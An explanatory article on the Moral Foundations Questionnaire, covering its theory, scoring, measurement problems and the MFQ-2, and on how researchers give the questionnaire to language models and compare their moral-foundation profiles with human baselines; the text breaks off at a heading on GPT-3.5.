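# How language models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, compared with people

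## What does the Moral Foundations Questionnaire measure in people?

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is a survey that measures how much weight a person gives to five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The American psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek wrote it to test Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgment rests on several distinct kinds of intuition, and that people and cultures weight these differently. It is best known for its use in studying politics, because American liberals and conservatives tend to answer it differently. Since 2022 researchers have also given it to language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, and compared their answers with people's. How well the questionnaire measures people limits how much these comparisons can show.

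### The theory

Haidt and Craig Joseph published the theory in 2004, in an article Haidt calls his first statement of it. Most moral psychologists at the time treated morality as a matter of justice, rights and welfare. Haidt and Joseph went through lists of virtues from many cultures and kept those that were widespread and for which evolutionary theorists had already published an explanation. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) describes the five clusters that resulted.

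Care is concern for the suffering of others, the feeling most people have when they see a man kick a dog. Fairness covers cheating, unequal treatment and favours never returned; a driver who skips a long queue for the ferry offends against it. Loyalty means standing by one's group, and its opposite is betrayal, as when a player passes the team's tactics to the other side. Authority concerns respect for rank and tradition, along with the duties of those who lead, and a pupil who swears at a teacher breaches it. Sanctity grew, on this account, out of disgust at contamination, and it covers whatever people think can degrade the body or the soul. A family that cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it has hurt nobody, yet many people feel that the family did something wrong. (Some papers write harm, ingroup and purity where this account has care, loyalty and sanctity.)

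Graham and colleagues call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, since they protect individuals, and the other three the binding foundations, since they hold groups together. They warn against treating these categories as simply left and right. Communist states put the group far above the individual, and libertarians, who often vote with the right, value individual liberty. They also describe the foundations as innate, meaning that the mind has some structure before experience, which upbringing and culture then revise.

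### The questions and the scoring

Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008) has two parts. In the first, respondents rate how relevant 15 considerations, such as "whether or not someone was cruel", are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. The scale runs from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the second, they rate their agreement with 15 statements, such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). This scale has no neutral option, since 2 is slight disagreement and 3 is slight agreement. Each foundation has six items, three in each part.

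Two more items are attention checks and do not count toward the scores. One is whether being good at math is relevant to right and wrong, and the other is the statement that it is better to do good than to do bad.

Ines, an invented respondent, gives the math item a 0 and the doing-good item a 5, so her answers count. For care, she rates emotional suffering 4, care for the weak 4 and cruelty 5. She gives 4 to the statement that compassion is the most crucial virtue, 5 to the one about hurting a defenseless animal, and 2 to "It can never be right to kill a human being". Her six answers add up to 24 out of 30. Some researchers report that sum, and others divide it by six to get a mean between 0 and 5, which here is 4.00. The other foundations are scored the same way. The last column of the table gives the average for politically moderate Americans, converted from the sums printed on the form.

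| Foundation | Relevance answers | Agreement answers | Sum | Mean | Moderate Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 2 | 24 | 4.00 | 3.37 |
| Fairness | 4, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 1 | 22 | 3.67 | 3.42 |
| Loyalty | 1, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 13 | 2.17 | 2.67 |
| Authority | 2, 1, 3 | 4, 0, 2 | 12 | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| Sanctity | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 1 | 8 | 1.33 | 2.10 |

The five means together are Ines's foundation profile. The profile is steep, because her individualizing answers average 3.83 and her binding answers average 1.83. Single items can be crude measures, as with the one on killing. Ines would allow killing in self-defence, and that view takes three points off her care score although it has little to do with how compassionate she is.

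The overall level of a profile is easier to distort than its shape, because agreeing more with any scored item raises a score. Someone who circles 4 for every item gets 4.00 on all five foundations, an even profile with no moral content. The math item is there partly to detect acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Graham and colleagues (2009) used a similar item about believing in astrology. In their first study, 65 people (4% of the sample) rated it in the upper half of the scale. Those 65 had higher averages on all five foundations than the other participants, and their answers varied less.

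### How liberals and conservatives answer

In *When morality opposes justice*, published before most of the data were collected, Haidt and Graham (2007) predicted as a first approximation that liberals build their morality on two foundations and conservatives on all five. Justice would then make up half of morality for a liberal and a fifth for a conservative.

In the first of the 2009 studies, 1,613 adults who had registered on Project Implicit, a research website open to anyone, rated the relevance items. Liberals rated care and fairness higher than conservatives did, and conservatives rated loyalty, authority and sanctity higher than liberals did. Political identity predicted all five scores even after Graham and colleagues took account of age, gender, education and income, and the pattern held among Americans, among Britons and in a mixed group from other countries. The second study added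 agreement items and had 2,212 American participants, of whom 1,174 called themselves liberal and 500 conservative. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, later printed the means from this sample:

| Foundation | Liberals, relevance | Conservatives, relevance | Liberals, agreement | Conservatives, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.00 | 3.43 | 3.53 | 2.98 |
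| Fairness | 3.78 | 3.11 | 3.76 | 3.05 |
| Loyalty | 2.60 | 2.72 | 1.85 | 2.32 |
| Authority | 2.44 | 2.88 | 2.39 | 3.58 |
| Sanctity | 2.33 | 3.02 | 1.63 | 3.04 |

Liberals and conservatives differ most clearly in the gap between their ratings of the two clusters. Liberals rate the individualizing foundations about 1.4 points above the binding ones on relevance and 1.7 points above on agreement. For conservatives, the gap is 0.4 on relevance and practically zero on agreement. Conservatives thus rate the clusters roughly evenly, though their agreement scores for individual foundations still range from 2.32 for loyalty to 3.58 for authority. Care is their highest score on relevance, and they don't generally rate it below the binding foundations. The two groups also overlap a good deal. Standard deviations within each group are between about 0.7 and 1.1 points, as large as many of the differences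 between group averages, and the groups rate the relevance of loyalty almost the same.

The claim that conservatives give more weight to the binding foundations has broader support than the claim that liberals give more weight to care and fairness. In the third 2009 study, 8,193 visitors to YourMorals.org, the researchers' own survey site, said how much money they would want to do things like kick a dog in the head or renounce their citizenship. Conservatives demanded more for violations of the binding foundations, as predicted. But conservatives were also very slightly less willing to take money for violations of care and fairness, after Graham and colleagues adjusted for religious attendance and other differences. They suggest that conservatives dislike trading any moral rule for a payoff. That may be right, though they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

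The relevance ratings have been called "self-theories", meaning people's beliefs about what drives their moral judgments, which may be wrong. A respondent can sincerely rate loyalty as irrelevant and still be furious at a friend who betrays a secret. The agreement items come somewhat closer to measuring actual judgments, and the Moral Foundations Vignettes, in which people rate how wrong concrete acts are, come closer still.

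### Do the items hang together, and do they mean the same to everyone?

Researchers use Cronbach's alpha to check whether people who score high on one item of a scale, such as "authority", also tend to score high on the others. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, alpha is roughly *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). It is usually between 0 and 1, and by convention 0.70 or higher is acceptable. In the first 2009 study, the three sanctity items reached 0.70, which implies an average correlation of about 0.44. The three authority items reached only 0.39, which implies an average correlation of about 0.18, so whether someone cared about respect for authority weakly predicted whether they cared about duties of rank.

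Alpha rises with the number of items, as the formula implies. In the 2,212-person sample, Graham and colleagues reported middling values of 0.71 for care, 0.69 for fairness, 0.58 for loyalty, 0.73 for authority and 0.83 for sanctity. A low alpha doesn't by itself show that a scale is poor, because short scales that cover a broad idea tend to have one. Six rewordings of a single question would have a high alpha but measure very little. Alpha also depends on who answers, because it is calculated from differences between respondents. The same items can therefore correlate more strongly in one population than in another.

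Measurement invariance means that a scale measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. A German and an American who are equally loyal to their countries might well respond differently to the loyalty item "I am proud of my country's history", because the histories differ. Comparing average loyalty scores would then wrongly suggest a difference in loyalty. Psychologists test for this problem in three steps. They check whether the items sort into the same foundations in each group, then whether each item tracks its foundation equally strongly, and then whether people with the same underlying concern give the same answer. Averages can be compared directly only if the scale passes the third step.

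The MFQ often fails these steps. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). In a comparison of Iran with the United States, the questionnaire failed all three steps, and the researchers had trouble even translating the item about acts that are wrong because they are unnatural. Iurino and Saucier tested a 20-item version in 27 countries and concluded that it could not support comparisons between them. The MFQ can also fail within one country. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) cites a study by Davis and colleagues in which it failed the third step between Black and White Americans, and a meta-analysis in which the foundation scores of Black respondents had almost no relation to their politics.

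### The 2023 revision

These failures were one reason for a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2. The other was the criticism that the old fairness scale mixed two ideas and mostly left out concern about inequality. People use "fairness" to mean both that everyone should get the same and that everyone should get what they have earned. Atari and colleagues therefore replaced fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. Equality items concern equal incomes and equal shares. Proportionality items concern reward for merit and effort, for instance that a worker's raise should reflect their effort.

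The MFQ-2 also drops the relevance format, which had lowered consistency and confused some researchers, and presents all 36 items as statements. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). The midpoint is therefore 3, compared with 2.5 on the old questionnaire, so raw scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

The team started with 116 candidate items and narrowed them down over successive rounds, first in the United States and India, then in those two countries and Iran, and then in the United States, Ecuador and China. The main study had 3,902 participants in 19 further countries, including Argentina, Egypt, Japan, Nigeria, Russia and Saudi Arabia. A survey company recruited about 205 people in each country to match the population on traits such as age and gender. A final study with participants from the United States,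 India and Canada brought the number of populations to 25.

The correlation between equality and proportionality was weak on average, at 0.21 across the 19 countries, with a high of 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates and approximately zero in Belgium. People further to the right politically scored lower on equality and higher on proportionality, a difference the single fairness score had obscured. Reliability also improved, with every foundation in every country reaching at least 0.73 on an index related to alpha.

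Comparisons between countries are safer with the MFQ-2 than with the old version, but they still have limits. Five of the six foundations passed a test of whether their averages can be compared across countries. Sanctity failed, and the item about treating the body as a temple contributed most to the failure. Egyptian participants averaged above 4 on five foundations and 3.56 on equality, while Japanese participants averaged between 2.27 and 3.14 on all six. Some of that gap may reflect moral differences, and some may reflect a habit of choosing strong or cautious answers. The test can't detect such a habit if it shifts every item by the same amount, because the effect looks the same as a real difference in concern.

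Atari and colleagues mapped which foundations go together in each of 19 countries. In 16 of them, all six foundations formed a single cluster. The division into individualizing and binding foundations, which was clear among American visitors to YourMorals.org, appeared in recognizable form only in Ireland and New Zealand.

### Disputes about the instrument

A model of five separate foundations fits people's MFQ answers poorly nearly everywhere, although critics often attribute the problem to non-Western samples. Zakharin and Bates collected published results for the comparative fit index, which measures how well the model reproduces the correlations among the items. A perfect fit is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. The index was 0.68 for both South Korean and Swedish students, 0.83 for a national sample in New Zealand, and 0.82 for the 26,014 Americans in the original validation.

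It is less clear what this misfit means, because in most of these studies five foundations still fitted better than two or one, and some of the misfit comes from how people use the form. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analysed responses from 464,229 people in five samples. Their model fitted much better once it allowed for the two question formats, relevance and agreement. Liberals' mean scores suggest why this would help, since they average 2.33 on the relevance of sanctity but only 1.63 on agreement with its statements. Zakharin and Bates split loyalty into loyalty to clan and to country, separated purity from sanctity, and added factors including a general one for acquiescence. Their model fitted well, and the fit held up in four more samples. Their evidence suggests that the standard five scores are usable summaries of answers that don't divide quite so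 neatly, and that a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 on one foundation deserves little attention.

A deeper objection is that there is only one foundation. Elliot Turiel's influential definition of morality limited it to justice, rights and welfare. More recently, the psychologist Kurt Gray has argued that all moral judgment depends on perceived harm. In his view, people condemn the family that ate its dog because at some level they see a victim, whether the dog, the children or the family's own character. Haidt and his colleagues respond with field research from India, Brazil and the United States, in which less Westernized participants treated matters of food, sex and dress as moral even when no one was harmed. The chapter *Moral Foundations Theory*, by the theory's founders, also defends having several foundations on practical grounds, arguing that this view led to findings missed by "monists",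 who recognize only one.

Neither reply fully answers Gray, who can say that the participants saw harm where the researchers saw none. Statistics will not settle the dispute either, because people who regard impurity as a special kind of harm would still produce a separate sanctity score. But much of the questionnaire's usefulness doesn't depend on who is right. A high sanctity score still means that someone endorses statements about chastity, disgust and God, and Atari and colleagues cite evidence that such people also attend religious services more often and are more easily disgusted. Care scores likewise correlate with empathy.

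Haidt and his colleagues treat the foundations as sources of political views, but Zakharin and Bates cite work by Smith, Hatemi and their colleagues in which people's scores shifted over time and seemed to follow their politics. On the website of his book The Righteous Mind, Haidt objected that critics who found the foundations unstable had scored each one from two items, while the shortest version he and his colleagues will endorse has 20 items in total. That is a fair objection about stability, because noisy scores vary from one test to the next. But it doesn't apply to an experiment by Ciuk, also cited by Zakharin and Bates, in which adding partisan cues to the items changed how much people endorsed them. So the MFQ at least partly measures how people answer as members of a political side.

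### Who the human baselines are

A human baseline is the sample of people that a researcher compares a model with. For the MFQ, it has mostly been people who came across a website and chose to take a survey. Liberals outnumber conservatives by more than two to one in the 2,212-person Project Implicit sample and by more than four to one among the YourMorals.org visitors of 2009. Students make up much of the rest. Zakharin and Bates recruited 2,271 people in Britain from the University of Edinburgh and the surrounding community. After attention checks removed about a tenth of them, the average age was 25.

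Graham and colleagues say that such samples can support comparisons between the liberals and conservatives within them, but that the exact averages should not be treated as those of Americans or of humanity. An early report from a nationally representative American survey found the same political pattern. The MFQ-2 samples are better balanced, though small, at about 200 people per country. Some researchers who have models answer for particular nations use human data from 48 countries.

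A base model is a language model trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word. It continues whatever text it receives, so after a survey question it may produce another survey question. Post-training is further training, some of it on human ratings of the model's replies, that turns a base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The prompt is the text the model receives, here the instructions, the scale and one or more items. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how the program picks among them. If a model gives "5" a probability of 70% and "4" a probability of 30% for the cruelty item, it will answer 5 every time at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it will answer 4 in about three runs out of ten, and higher temperatures bring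 the two probabilities closer together. A researcher who has one model fill in the MFQ a hundred times can therefore get a hundred slightly different answer sheets from the same respondent.

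## How is the questionnaire given to a model, and how are its scores compared with people's?

A person taking the MFQ reads the instructions and circles 32 numbers. To give it to a language model, a researcher has to decide how to word the instructions, how many items to show at a time, and how to get a number from the model's reply. There is no standard procedure for this, so two studies of the same model can report different profiles partly because their methods differ.

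### Asking the questions

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ to Google's PaLM and to four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. They prompted the model to label how relevant a sentence is to right and wrong, listed the six possible labels, and included "The sky is blue" as a labelled example. They varied the example's label from run to run because a model might copy it. They asked each item 50 times and repeated the instructions each time, so that neither the order of the items nor the model's earlier answers could affect the result.

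Later chat assistants tend to add commentary when asked for a number. Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and the open model Wizard-Vicuna 30B. Through trial and error, they settled on a prompt that tells the model to return only a number, stay within the scale and not explain itself. Claude at first refused to answer or added justifications, and complied only after they tightened the instructions. ChatGPT complied more readily but kept giving answers near the middle of the scale on contested subjects such as gender roles. Revising the prompt this way makes the test somewhat artificial, since a user who asks about chastity in an ordinary chat would probably get a discussion and no number.

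A researcher can show the items in three ways, which *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) calls single-item, sequential and battery presentation. Single-item presentation puts each question in a fresh conversation, sequential presentation asks the questions in turn within one conversation, and battery presentation shows the whole form at once and asks for all the answers in one reply. To compare them, Kreutner and colleagues had ten models answer in the role of each of 7,530 participants in an American election survey, who had rated their feelings toward 16 social groups. With the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, the battery format brought the spread of answers within each demographic group about 8% closer to the human spread than single items did, and took less than half the computing time. The choice between these two formats made little difference to how well the model predicted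 any one person's answers. The best format varied among the smaller models.

A model that sees the whole MFQ in one conversation can keep its answers consistent with one another, as a person might, but the order of the items may affect them. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, used this format and shuffled the items. Giving each item in a fresh conversation removes the problem of order, but it also removes any link between the answers, so the researcher can't find out whether a model that rates cruelty highly on one run also rates emotional suffering highly on that run. Small models may be unable to complete the whole form. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, tried it on six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Google's Gemma 4 E4B gave readable answers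 to 27 of the 32 items, and the three Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave none. Andersen and Dichas therefore switched to one item per conversation.

Most researchers discard invalid answers, and if there are too many, they drop the model. Nunes and colleagues reported results for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 but not for Gemini Pro or Llama 2, which did not produce valid answers. Abdulhai and colleagues left out the smallest GPT-3 version because its replies often had nothing to do with the question. Published profiles therefore describe the models that give enough valid answers. Discarding individual answers can also distort a score. If a model refuses to answer only the item about men and women having different roles, its authority score is based on the other five items, which may be less contested.

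Software can block every token (a word or piece of a word) that isn't part of a permitted answer. The model then always gives a valid answer, even when it would otherwise have refused.

### From output to a score

Suppose a model answering on a scale from 1 to 6 has a 45% chance of answering 6, a 35% chance of answering 5 and a 20% chance of answering 4. A majority vote over many runs scores the item as 6, while the mean of many sampled answers is 5.25. The mean of ten sampled answers is typically off by about a quarter of a point.

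Abdulhai and colleagues chose the majority vote because no person could circle a mean such as 5.25. The vote discards information, though, since a model that answers 6 every time gets the same score as one that does so 45% of the time. They set the temperature to 0 for their 50 runs, so the answers varied essentially because the example label did, not because of random sampling. DaVinci3, a GPT-3 version probably trained on human feedback, gave the same answer in every run to five of the first ten items.

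Researchers who can read the model's probabilities can skip the sampling. Andersen and Dichas take the raw numbers, called logits, that the model computes for the six digits as its next token. Writing *z*ₖ for the logit of digit *k*, they convert these into probabilities that add up to 1 and average the digits with those weights:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*₆)]

score = 1·*p*₁ + 2·*p*₂ + … + 6·*p*₆

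In the example this gives exactly 5.25, which the average of repeated samples at temperature 1 would approach. But the first formula ignores every token other than the six digits. If the model's most likely output was a sentence, the digits may share 2% of the total probability, and the score then depends entirely on how that 2% is divided among them. One of the Norwegian models, NorMistral-7B, almost always favoured the digit 1 until Andersen and Dichas ended each prompt with "Svar:", Norwegian for "Answer:". They tried four such endings on two of the models and found that the scores changed but the ranking of the foundations mostly stayed the same.

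Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a similar average for the Moral Foundations Vignettes, on a scale from 0 to 4. He multiplied each of the three most likely answers by its probability and added up the results. His formula doesn't divide by the total of the three probabilities, so a model that gives "4" a probability of 95% and spreads the rest over words that aren't ratings would score 3.8 instead of 4. The error is small when the three probabilities add up to nearly 100%. He could get probabilities only for xAI's models and for the OpenAI models that don't reason in text before answering. For the others, he averaged ten replies, which estimates the same quantity with more noise.

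Answers read from first-token probabilities can also depend on how the options are laid out. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a fixed-choice answer, using 32 million simulated responses to American and German political surveys. Across ten open-weight models, restricting the model to choosing one of the valid options predicted people's answers best overall. Reading first-token probabilities did poorly with small models and was sensitive to layout even with large ones. The study laid out the same options in four ways, with and without index labels and in both orders, and measured agreement between the layouts with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. For the largest models, kappa was 0.74 with restricted choice and 0.27 with first-token probabilities.

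Kreutner and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, draw on its results and advise against using token probabilities at all. Their advice applies only partly to the MFQ, because they want to predict how people of a given age or party will answer, and such predictions can be checked against people's actual answers. There are no correct answers against which to check a model's default answers, the ones it gives without an assigned identity. Sensitivity to layout is a drawback for either purpose, however, and is a reason to trust a profile more when two scoring methods agree on it. Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) include this check in *EvalMORAAL*, a study of 20 models, by scoring answers to moral survey questions both from probabilities and from direct ratings.

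### Measuring the distance from people

With a score for each foundation, the researcher can compare the model's profile with a human baseline. The simplest measure is the sum of absolute differences, which Abdulhai and colleagues use. Where *x* is the model's score on a foundation and *m* is the human average, it is

|*x* − *m*| for care + |*x* − *m*| for fairness + … + |*x* − *m*| for sanctity.

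Ines, the invented respondent with the steep profile, is 0.63 + 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.75 + 0.77 = 2.90 points from moderate Americans. Someone who scored 0.58 above the moderates on every foundation, perhaps only because of acquiescence, would also be 2.90 points away, because the sum doesn't show the direction of the differences. Half a point also counts the same on a foundation where nearly everyone scores alike as on one where scores vary widely.

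The standardized mean difference deals with variation, one foundation at a time. It is

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*,

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two averages and *s* is a standard deviation that combines the spread of both groups. A *d* of 1 means that the averages are one standard deviation apart. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues calculated it from the answers of all their models pooled together, and their results show how much depends on the divisor. When the models played invented conservatives, they scored 1.13 points above human conservatives on loyalty and 1.38 above them on authority. The corresponding values of *d* were 0.89 and 2.64. The gap in points was about a fifth larger for authority, yet *d* was three times as large, because the divisor was about 1.27 for loyalty and only 0.52 for authority. A large *d* can therefore mean that the models gave nearly uniform answers, and not that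 their average was especially far from people's.

Five separate values of *d* still leave out the relations between foundations. People who score high on care usually score high on fairness too, so a model that is high on both departs from people in one way more than in two. Squared Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

*D*² = (**x** − **m**)ᵀ **C**⁻¹ (**x** − **m**)

Here **x** is the list of the model's five scores and **m** is the list of human averages. **C** is the human covariance matrix, a table of how much each foundation varies and how much each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, **C**⁻¹, gives less weight to differences in directions where people vary more. If the foundations were uncorrelated, *D*² would be the sum of the squared *z*-scores, where a *z*-score is the difference from the human average in standard deviations.

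### A worked example from Norway

Andersen and Dichas compared their six models with 1,282 Norwegians, whom the survey company Kantar had recruited from its web panel in September 2021. People with higher education were slightly overrepresented. Enstad and Finseraas, who collected the data, had already removed 35 inattentive respondents. The models were small, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and answered the same Norwegian translation of the questionnaire as the people.

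Answers on this form run from 1 to 6, and each foundation score is the sum of six answers, so it ranges from 6 to 36. Subtracting 6 from the score and then dividing by 6 converts it to the 0–5 scale of the American form. The Norwegian care average of 26.7 becomes 3.45, close to the 3.37 for moderate Americans. The table compares the Norwegian averages with Gemma 4 E4B's default answers.

| Foundation | Gemma 4 E4B | Norwegian mean | Norwegian SD | Difference | *z* | *z*² |
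|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 34.7 | 26.7 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 1.90 | 3.63 |
| Fairness | 34.7 | 27.0 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 2.03 | 4.11 |
| Loyalty | 24.2 | 21.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Authority | 22.1 | 22.0 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Sanctity | 24.7 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The absolute differences add up to 23.1 points and the squared *z*-scores to about 8.9. Care and fairness account for 7.7 of that 8.9. Among the Norwegians, however, these two foundations correlate at *r* = 0.61. For two correlated scores, the Mahalanobis formula reduces to

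*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*r* *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *r*²),

which here is (3.63 − 4.71 + 4.11) / 0.63, or about 4.8. The other three foundations would add 1.2 if they were independent. Given their correlations with care, fairness and one another, they add only about 0.6, mostly because Gemma's sanctity score is high for a respondent with an average authority score. The published total is 5.42.

The signs of the differences strongly affect *D*². If Gemma had scored 8.0 points above the Norwegians on care but 7.7 points below them on fairness, the squared *z*-scores would be the same, but *D*² for the two foundations would rise from 4.8 to almost 20, because hardly any Norwegians combine very high care with very low fairness.

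The figure of 5.42 comes from the run that listed the answers from low to high. Reversing the scale lowered it to 2.80. Andersen and Dichas report 3.65 as their main result, based on the average of the two profiles.

They read a lower *D*² as more human-like, but this needs care, because the respondents' own average *D*² is 5. It would be 5 for any data, since there are five foundations and the covariances are calculated from the respondents' own scores. Gemma, at 5.42, is therefore about as far from the centre as an ordinary Norwegian. If the scores followed a normal distribution, more than a third of people would be further out. Real people are spread around the average, so a respondent with a *D*² near 0 would be unusual.

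A form with a 4 for every item can also have a low *D*². Calculated from the published means, standard deviations and correlations, its *D*² is about 2.0, much closer to the Norwegian average than Gemma's answers were. Andersen and Dichas therefore excluded the three models, out of six, that failed the attention checks before comparing the distances of the rest.

### What a model counts as

All these comparisons depend on whether the model is treated as one respondent, as the average of a population or as many respondents, which is often left unstated. Gemma's care score of 34.7 looks quite different in each case.

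If we treat Gemma as one respondent, it scores 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, where a small share of Norwegians would also score. Andersen and Dichas treat models this way, describing a model's profile as a single point within the human distribution. A majority vote is also consistent with this approach, because it gives the model one permissible answer per item.

The same score is extreme if it is treated as a population average. The gap of 8.0 points equals 1.33 on the American form's scale, and American liberals and conservatives differ by less than 0.6 on care. Averages vary much less than individuals do, so a gap that is ordinary for one person would be very large for a country. Researchers treat a model's scores as population averages, sometimes without meaning to, whenever they compare its profile with group averages to find the nearest group.

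Comparing a model's answers with a population average makes more sense when the researcher asked the model to estimate that average. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, had models estimate the moral norms of 48 nations and compared the estimates with survey data from 90,802 people. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the researchers asked how the average person in each country would answer, put every question ten times, and measured the gap as a Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. In that design, a gap is an error in the model's estimate of other people's answers, so it is weak evidence about the model's own default profile.

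Nunes and colleagues count each run as a respondent, which lets them calculate standard deviations and other statistics that psychologists use for samples of people. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues treat pooled answers from four models as one sample and compare it with the human sample using *t*-tests, which check whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. They acknowledge that pooling can hide differences between the models, and say they did it partly because some models hardly varied from run to run. It is doubtful that runs can be treated like people in such statistics, because their spread comes largely from settings the researcher chose, such as the temperature.

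Treating a model's answers as coming from many respondents makes more sense with persona prompts, which tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Kreutner and colleagues tested 7,530 simulated participants, each with their own age, income and politics, and each matched to a real person whose answers were on file. The simulated answers therefore varied because the descriptions differed as well as by chance, and the researchers could compare this variation with that among the real people's answers.

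## Why did the first models tested look conservative?

Delphi, one of the earliest models to take the MFQ, looked liberal. The Allen Institute for AI released it in October 2021. Its developers had further trained a text model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million moral judgments, drawn from datasets that crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) had labelled. Delphi reads a description of an everyday action and judges it good, bad or discretionary.

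In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) had to adapt the questionnaire because Delphi can't answer on a scale from 0 to 5. They turned each relevance item into ten statements and gave points for verdicts that treated the consideration as morally important. Delphi agreed with all the agreement items, which would have given every foundation full marks, so they also counted how often it rejected mildly opposing statements, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history".

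Care and fairness scored highest, followed by authority and sanctity, with loyalty last. Fraser and colleagues attribute this profile to the crowd workers who labelled Delphi's training data. These workers seem to have been mostly young and well educated. Fraser and colleagues also cite evidence that American crowd workers lean liberal, but had no information on the politics of Delphi's labellers.

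The ranking alone is weak evidence of a liberal profile. Liberals stand out by the size of the gap between the two clusters. Delphi's scores run from 0 to 1 and have no human baseline, so we can't tell whether its gap is large. Its judgments of concrete cases didn't look especially liberal either. Delphi labeled it wrong for the family to eat its dog, and did the same for four other disgusting but harmless acts. It also labeled 11 of 16 merely odd acts wrong, including putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad, so it may simply have been prone to label acts wrong.

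### GPT-3 and PaLM

The conservative results came from general-purpose models. In a study released in 2023 and published in conference proceedings in 2024, Abdulhai and colleagues tested a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM that Google had tuned to follow instructions. They also tested four versions of GPT-3: the smaller Babbage and Curie, and the larger DaVinci2 and DaVinci3. They ran each item 50 times to get each model's default scores, then summed the absolute differences between those scores and the averages of human groups.

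The human averages came from three datasets, each divided by self-reported politics: the 1,613 Project Implicit participants from 2009, 7,226 American college students who had used YourMorals.org, and 478 South Korean students who took the survey for course credit. Each cell of the table gives the distances from liberals, moderates and conservatives, in that order.

| Model | Project Implicit | American students | Korean students |
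|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage | 6.87 / 4.32 / 3.23 | 7.37 / 4.52 / 2.60 | 5.07 / 3.92 / 3.30 |
| Curie | 6.10 / 5.15 / 4.77 | 6.53 / 3.75 / 4.10 | 4.70 / 4.05 / 3.50 |
| DaVinci2 | 4.03 / 1.48 / 1.23 | 4.83 / 2.98 / 2.57 | 3.53 / 2.88 / 2.57 |
| DaVinci3 | 4.03 / 3.42 / 2.77 | 3.87 / 2.62 / 2.90 | 1.83 / 1.82 / 2.07 |
| PaLM | 3.88 / 2.75 / 2.77 | 4.38 / 1.53 / 2.10 | 2.08 / 0.93 / 0.90 |

Abdulhai and colleagues classify each model by its nearest group. DaVinci2 was nearest to the Project Implicit conservatives, at a distance of 1.23, and more than three times as far from the liberals. Babbage was nearest to American conservatives, and Curie and PaLM were nearest to Korean conservatives. The exception was DaVinci3, which was nearest to Korean moderates.

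Some of these labels depend on very small differences in distance. PaLM was 0.90 from Korean conservatives and 0.93 from Korean moderates, and DaVinci3 was about equally far from Korean moderates and liberals. Changing one of a model's 30 answers by one point moves a foundation score by 0.17, which could reverse either order. DaVinci3's rating of the relevance of showing love for one's country also varied, with a standard deviation of 1.44 points across runs that differed only in the label on an irrelevant example.

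The models' distance from liberals is a more consistent result than their closeness to conservatives. In 15 comparisons (five models against three datasets), liberals were the furthest group in 14, while conservatives were the nearest in ten and moderates in five. So "not liberal" describes these models better than "conservative" does. The comparisons with Project Implicit data need some caution, because those participants rated only the relevance items, while the models answered both halves of the questionnaire.

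Abdulhai and colleagues then checked whether earlier text in the prompt changed the profiles. They put each of 50 random dialogues from BookCorpus, a large collection of books, before the questionnaire and scored the answers again. DaVinci2's fairness and loyalty scores changed little, while its care and authority scores varied more. PaLM's scores varied less overall. This makes it unlikely that the profiles resulted from one particular prompt. But it doesn't show that they reflect moral views, since a model that tended to choose answers near the middle of the scale would have equally steady scores.

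### The right-leaning answers of GPT-3.5

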